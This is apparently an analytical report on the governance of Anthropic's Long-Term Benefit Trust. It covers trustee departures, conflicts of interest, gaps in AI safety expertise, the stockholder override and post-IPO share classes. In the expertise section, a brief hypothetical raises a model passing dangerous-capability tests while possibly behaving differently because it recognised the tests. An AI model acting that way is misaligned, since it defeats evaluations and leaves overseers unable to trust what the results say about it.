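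Liddell fits better than Daniela Amodei. If she counted as Trust-appointed, the Trust would already have had three of five directors when Hastings joined, lost its majority when Liddell arrived and regained it with Narasimhan. Anthropic could still have written that the Trust's directors "now" made up a majority, but "now" would be an odd word for a majority the Trust had held for most of the previous year. "Trust-appointed" is also a strange term for a co-founder whom the Trust had only left in place. The recollection about her seat may still be right for 2024, since Anthropic added seats later and could have reassigned hers.

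If it is right, the Trust could have given the president's seat to an outsider from November 2024 onward, but did not. The trustees have not published an explanation. They may have judged that she was the best person for the seat, or they may not have considered the question yet.

The majority lasted 38 days, whoever the fourth director was. Kreps stepped down on May 22, 2026, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. That left the Trust with three of the six serving directors. If they disagreed with the other three, the charter's tie-break rule would give the decision to Dario Amodei, unless he had a conflict of interest.

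Kreps's seat was still empty on October 7. Two weeks later, Bilanz reported that the Trust chooses four of the seven directors, which was correct only if empty seats are counted. On the cover of its S-1, Anthropic wrote that the Trust's directors will form a majority of the board's "authorized members", a count that also includes empty seats. As of November 10, Anthropic had not announced a successor to Kreps.

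## What the turnover meant for the Trust's independence

Anthropic describes its trustees as independent of management and investors. Trustees can be independent in several ways: they can have no outside interests that might sway their votes, owe their seats to someone other than the company, know enough about AI to judge Anthropic's work for themselves, and hold power that nobody else can take away. The departures of Matheny and Christiano affected some of these kinds of independence much more than others.

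### Outside interests

Both departures count in the Trust's favour on conflicts of interest. Matheny left after three months over a potential conflict, and Christiano says he resigned before starting a job that would have created one.

But they were also the two trustees who knew most about AI. That may not be a coincidence, because governments, foundations and rival companies all want the same few experts. In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls Anthropic's main competitor. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that he is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial company. He could hardly have taken these roles while helping to choose Anthropic's directors. If the Trust is strict about conflicts of interest, it loses some of the people best able to do its work.

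If Matheny's problem was simply that he ran a policy institute, two later trustees had the same problem. Fontaine ran the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) when he joined and still ran it in October 2026. Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment when he joined. If, for example, CNAS recommended tighter limits on selling AI chips to China, which could hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, a sceptic could ask whether Fontaine's seat on the Trust had influenced the advice.

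Anthropic explained Matheny's exit in one sentence and did not say which outside policy work conflicts with being a trustee, so any answer is an inference. RAND had contributed to an executive order that put duties on companies like Anthropic, and Matheny was a trustee when Biden signed it. RAND also does much of its research under contract to the government, while CNAS and Carnegie mostly publish for a wider audience. Cuéllar had co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, which was similar to RAND's work, but he had finished before he joined the Trust and had already announced that he would leave Carnegie. Fontaine's case is harder to distinguish from Matheny's, because he would face much the same problem if officials asked CNAS to help draft rules for AI developers.

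Cuéllar left the Trust to become an executive at the company he had been overseeing, whereas Matheny and Christiano left to keep their other work from conflicting with the Trust. The Trust bars trustees from holding Anthropic shares, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company still has a reason to please its leaders. During Cuéllar's six and a half months on the Trust, it appointed Narasimhan to the board and elected Bernanke as a trustee. Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's votes, and he did give up his seat. A waiting period between leaving the Trust and joining the company would reduce this concern for future trustees.

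### Who chose the trustees

Anthropic picked all five founding trustees, and the trustees have elected everyone since. Turnover therefore gradually replaced trustees chosen by the company with trustees chosen by the Trust. Founding trustees held every filled seat until June 2025 and a majority of filled seats until January 2026, when only Shah remained. If every serving trustee voted, Bernanke's election in July 2026 was the first in which founding trustees were a minority of the voters.

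Filling the two empty seats quickly in 2024 would have given two new trustees a say in choosing directors much earlier, though the three original trustees would still have held a majority of the five votes. When Anthropic announced Hastings's appointment to the board in May 2025, the only trustees were people the company had picked.

A sceptic could add that the company's influence continues after the trustees it picked have left. Shah, Bahl and Robinson chose Fontaine, and people tend to elect colleagues they get on with. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". That gamble remains after the turnover,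 but the trustees now make it instead of the founders.

Anthropic also still has a say in the appointment of trustees. In 2023, according to Morley and colleagues, the trustees had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about each appointment. The final prospectus, which Anthropic gave investors in November 2026, describes a lighter duty. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the trustees appoint new members by majority vote and give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. The duty may have changed, or the prospectus may summarise the same duty in fewer words.

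Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on the committee that hears about new trustees in advance, so the committee is not independent of management. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, explains that Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee but exempts a "controlled company", and that Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board.

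Being told about a candidate gives the company much less power than a veto would. Executives may also know things about a candidate that the trustees don't, and the two groups have to work together afterwards. If the trustees elected a candidate the company opposed, that would be good evidence of independence, but they vote in private, so outsiders would probably never hear of the disagreement.

### Expertise in AI safety

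On May 31, 2024, Stein-Perlman wrote that it was "maybe quite concerning" if the Trust had lost its two AI safety experts and did not replace them with others. He also disliked that the Trust was putting people without a safety background on Anthropic's board. He counted Matheny as one of the two experts, although Matheny's field was security and technology policy and only Christiano did technical safety research.

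The trustees have since elected Fontaine, Cuéllar, Bernanke and Stubbs, none of whom made a career in AI safety research. Kingston, the business ethics professor, thought in August 2026 that the Trust might cover foreign policy and economic disruption well but had less to offer on people losing control of AI systems. As a partial exception, he noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The endorsement suggests that Bernanke takes the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that he can assess a safety test.

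Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reached a similar view in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. After reading the filing, he concluded that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". His criticism is milder than Stein-Perlman's because he accepts that the trustees may be good at overseeing a company.

When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said it wanted trustees with expertise "across a wide range of areas", and Daniela Amodei said his judgment would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. Kahn reports that she praised Stubbs for following data even when it contradicted the accepted view in his field. Shah pointed to Stubbs's experience of running large scientific projects with universities, government and national laboratories. Stubbs has also written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when a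 model can answer the same question in different ways, which is a problem of AI reliability, if not of catastrophic risk.

The case for trustees with varied backgrounds is strongest on national security. Matheny's departure left a gap there, and Fontaine and Stubbs both have relevant experience. Some of the worst outcomes Anthropic worries about, such as a hostile government misusing a powerful model, are security problems as much as technical ones. The trustees also choose directors rather than test models, and an economist or a diplomat may judge character and competence as well as a machine learning researcher would.

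Without Christiano, it is harder for the trustees to judge whether the directors are doing enough about safety. Suppose Anthropic's staff report that a new model passed its tests for dangerous abilities. Christiano could have asked whether the model might have behaved differently because it recognised the tests. A trustee without his background might not think to ask, or might have to rely on the company's own researchers for the answer. The trustees can request resources from Anthropic, so they could perhaps ask it to pay for an outside adviser, but the adviser would not have a vote.

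The board does not obviously make up for the lack of AI safety expertise. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, and Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience in an industry that must test its products before selling them is useful, but neither man is an AI safety researcher.

In its S-1, Anthropic still puts AI safety first among the fields of expertise it intends the trustees to have, ahead of national security, public policy and social enterprise. Stein-Perlman's worry has held up well on this point. The Trust replaced its national security expertise about eighteen months after Matheny left, but two and a half years after Christiano left, it had not elected another technical safety researcher. It could still elect one, since one of the five seats was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

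### The stockholder override

Even trustees with no conflicts and plenty of expertise would matter little if stockholders could take away their power whenever they used it. Morley and colleagues describe three ways of making important changes to the Trust:

- The trustees and the stockholders both agree.
- The trustees and Anthropic's directors both agree, but only until the Trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
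- A supermajority of stockholders agrees, without the trustees' consent.

The last of these is the stockholder override, which the lawyers call a "failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees. The lawyers add that the required supermajority grows over time as the technology becomes more powerful. The other two routes need the trustees' agreement, so the override has always been the only way to change the Trust against their wishes.

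Stein-Perlman's critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, is mainly about this provision. The Trust is meant to let trustees act against stockholders' financial interests, but if stockholders can rewrite its rules afterward, they can undo what the trustees did. They might never need to hold a vote, because trustees who expected to lose their powers might avoid upsetting them. Anthropic had used the word "supermajority" without giving a percentage, and Stein-Perlman suspected that it was keeping the details private because they would look bad. He objected to the secrecy but did not argue that the Trust should have unlimited power, since someone might need to step in if the trustees behaved badly.

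His suspicion about the motive is hard to test, since companies keep agreements private for many reasons. The argument about deterrence is stronger, but its strength depends on the threshold and on who can vote. Stockholders could easily use an override that needs 55% of the votes, but they might never be able to use one that needs 90%.

Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, puts the threshold at 75% of voting power until November 2025. The site's automated check rated this only partly right. A 75% vote was one of two routes, and the other involved majorities of founders' and preferred stock. The 75% was calculated without non-voting preferred shares and the Trust's own stock. This is weak evidence for the exact number, but it fits the lawyers' account of a threshold that rises over time.

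Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that Amazon and Google could not use an override, although they were the most obvious candidates to do so in 2024, having together invested about $6 billion. Neither owned voting shares, so neither could elect directors, and Anthropic would not count their shares towards a supermajority. The same was true of the Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought.

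Israel's reply addresses the concern about Amazon's and Google's votes, but not Stein-Perlman's whole argument. Leaving some shares out of the count gives the remaining stockholders more weight, and Stein-Perlman responded by asking who those stockholders were and how the distribution could change. Two years later, a scholarly comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic found that Anthropic had the better model but that a supermajority of its investors could end the arrangement, according to Fortune's summary (2026).

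Investors can also influence Anthropic without votes. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, asked Time what would happen when Anthropic ran short of money and needed a large technology company's help to stay competitive. Anthropic's directors might then accept terms they disliked, regardless of who had elected them.

Anthropic has since completed its initial public offering, on November 20, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale alongside it. But about $70.7 billion of its spending commitments fell due within twelve months of September 30. Google has promised another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions. Zinner adds that having such contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

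### Who holds the votes after the share sale

The public offering settled some of Stein-Perlman's questions about voting shares. Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, and Lichtenberg (2026) explains most of them in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of the general vote | Special powers | Claim on profits |
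|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | None | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None | None | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on "certain limited matters" | No |
| T | The Trust | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

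Israel's point about Amazon and Google still holds. Zinner puts their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4%, so together they own more than a quarter of the company, but they have no general vote. If either sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, those shares become voting Class A stock and the buyer gets the vote.

Public investors cannot outvote the founders either, because all the Class A shares together make up less than half of a general vote. Class F alone elects the other three directors, so the founders can keep Dario and Daniela Amodei on the board for as long as they agree to. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders.

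The Trust kept its majority of board seats, which limits the founders. Zinner says one of its four seats carries an additional approval requirement. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. On that reading, the "limited matters" on which employees vote would include a dispute over certain directors.

If the trustees elected a director who wanted to delay a profitable model and the founders objected, the employees might decide who won. Many of Anthropic's staff care about safety, so they would not necessarily back the founders. But they also work for the founders, and many people at AI companies own valuable stock. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, the company's staff, who held such stock, helped force his return. Employees are therefore a check on both the trustees and the founders, though probably a weaker one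 on the founders.

In 2024, critics feared that outside investors would overrule the trustees. By late 2026, the founders were best placed to do so, and two of them run the company that the trustees are supposed to hold to account. The S-1, as KSL quotes it, describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and founders who care about the mission may well protect the Trust from investors. But they would be a poor safeguard if the trustees' complaint was about the founders themselves.

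The balance of power will shift again when the founders leave. Class F disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the Trust's stock has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. KSL reports that directors will also move to staggered three-year terms, which will slow any attempt to take over the board. Trustees elected now may help choose the people who inherit that power, so a shortage of safety expertise could matter more later than it did in 2024.

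Even a Trust that controls the board may not control every decision about safety. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen a rule in the prospectus explicitly letting the board decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is clearer, and lets a safety committee inside the nonprofit halt a release.

### The Trust Agreement

Rijo lists the Trust Agreement among the exhibits to the S-1, so it appears to have become public on October 26, 2026, more than three years after Anthropic announced the Trust.

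In 2024, Time found the provision that lets stockholders overrule the Trust in Anthropic's incorporation documents. When loops read the September 2026 charter, it contained no such provision, and converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent, so loops inferred that the override must be in the Trust Agreement. Either Anthropic had removed it from the charter by then, or Time and loops understood the documents differently.

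Zinner reports from the prospectus that the Trust has five authorised positions and that trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. So the Trust did not shrink when Matheny and Christiano left, and no term limit forced Bahl and Robinson to leave.

Most coverage of the filing has been about the share classes, with much less on the rules for quorum, conflicts and removal, which all matter for judging what happened in 2024. If the Trust needed three trustees to act, a single absence could have stopped it from electing a director for more than a year. A conflict rule might have required Matheny to resign, or only to sit out certain votes. A trustee whom only fellow trustees can remove is less exposed to pressure from Anthropic than one whom the company can ask a court to dismiss.
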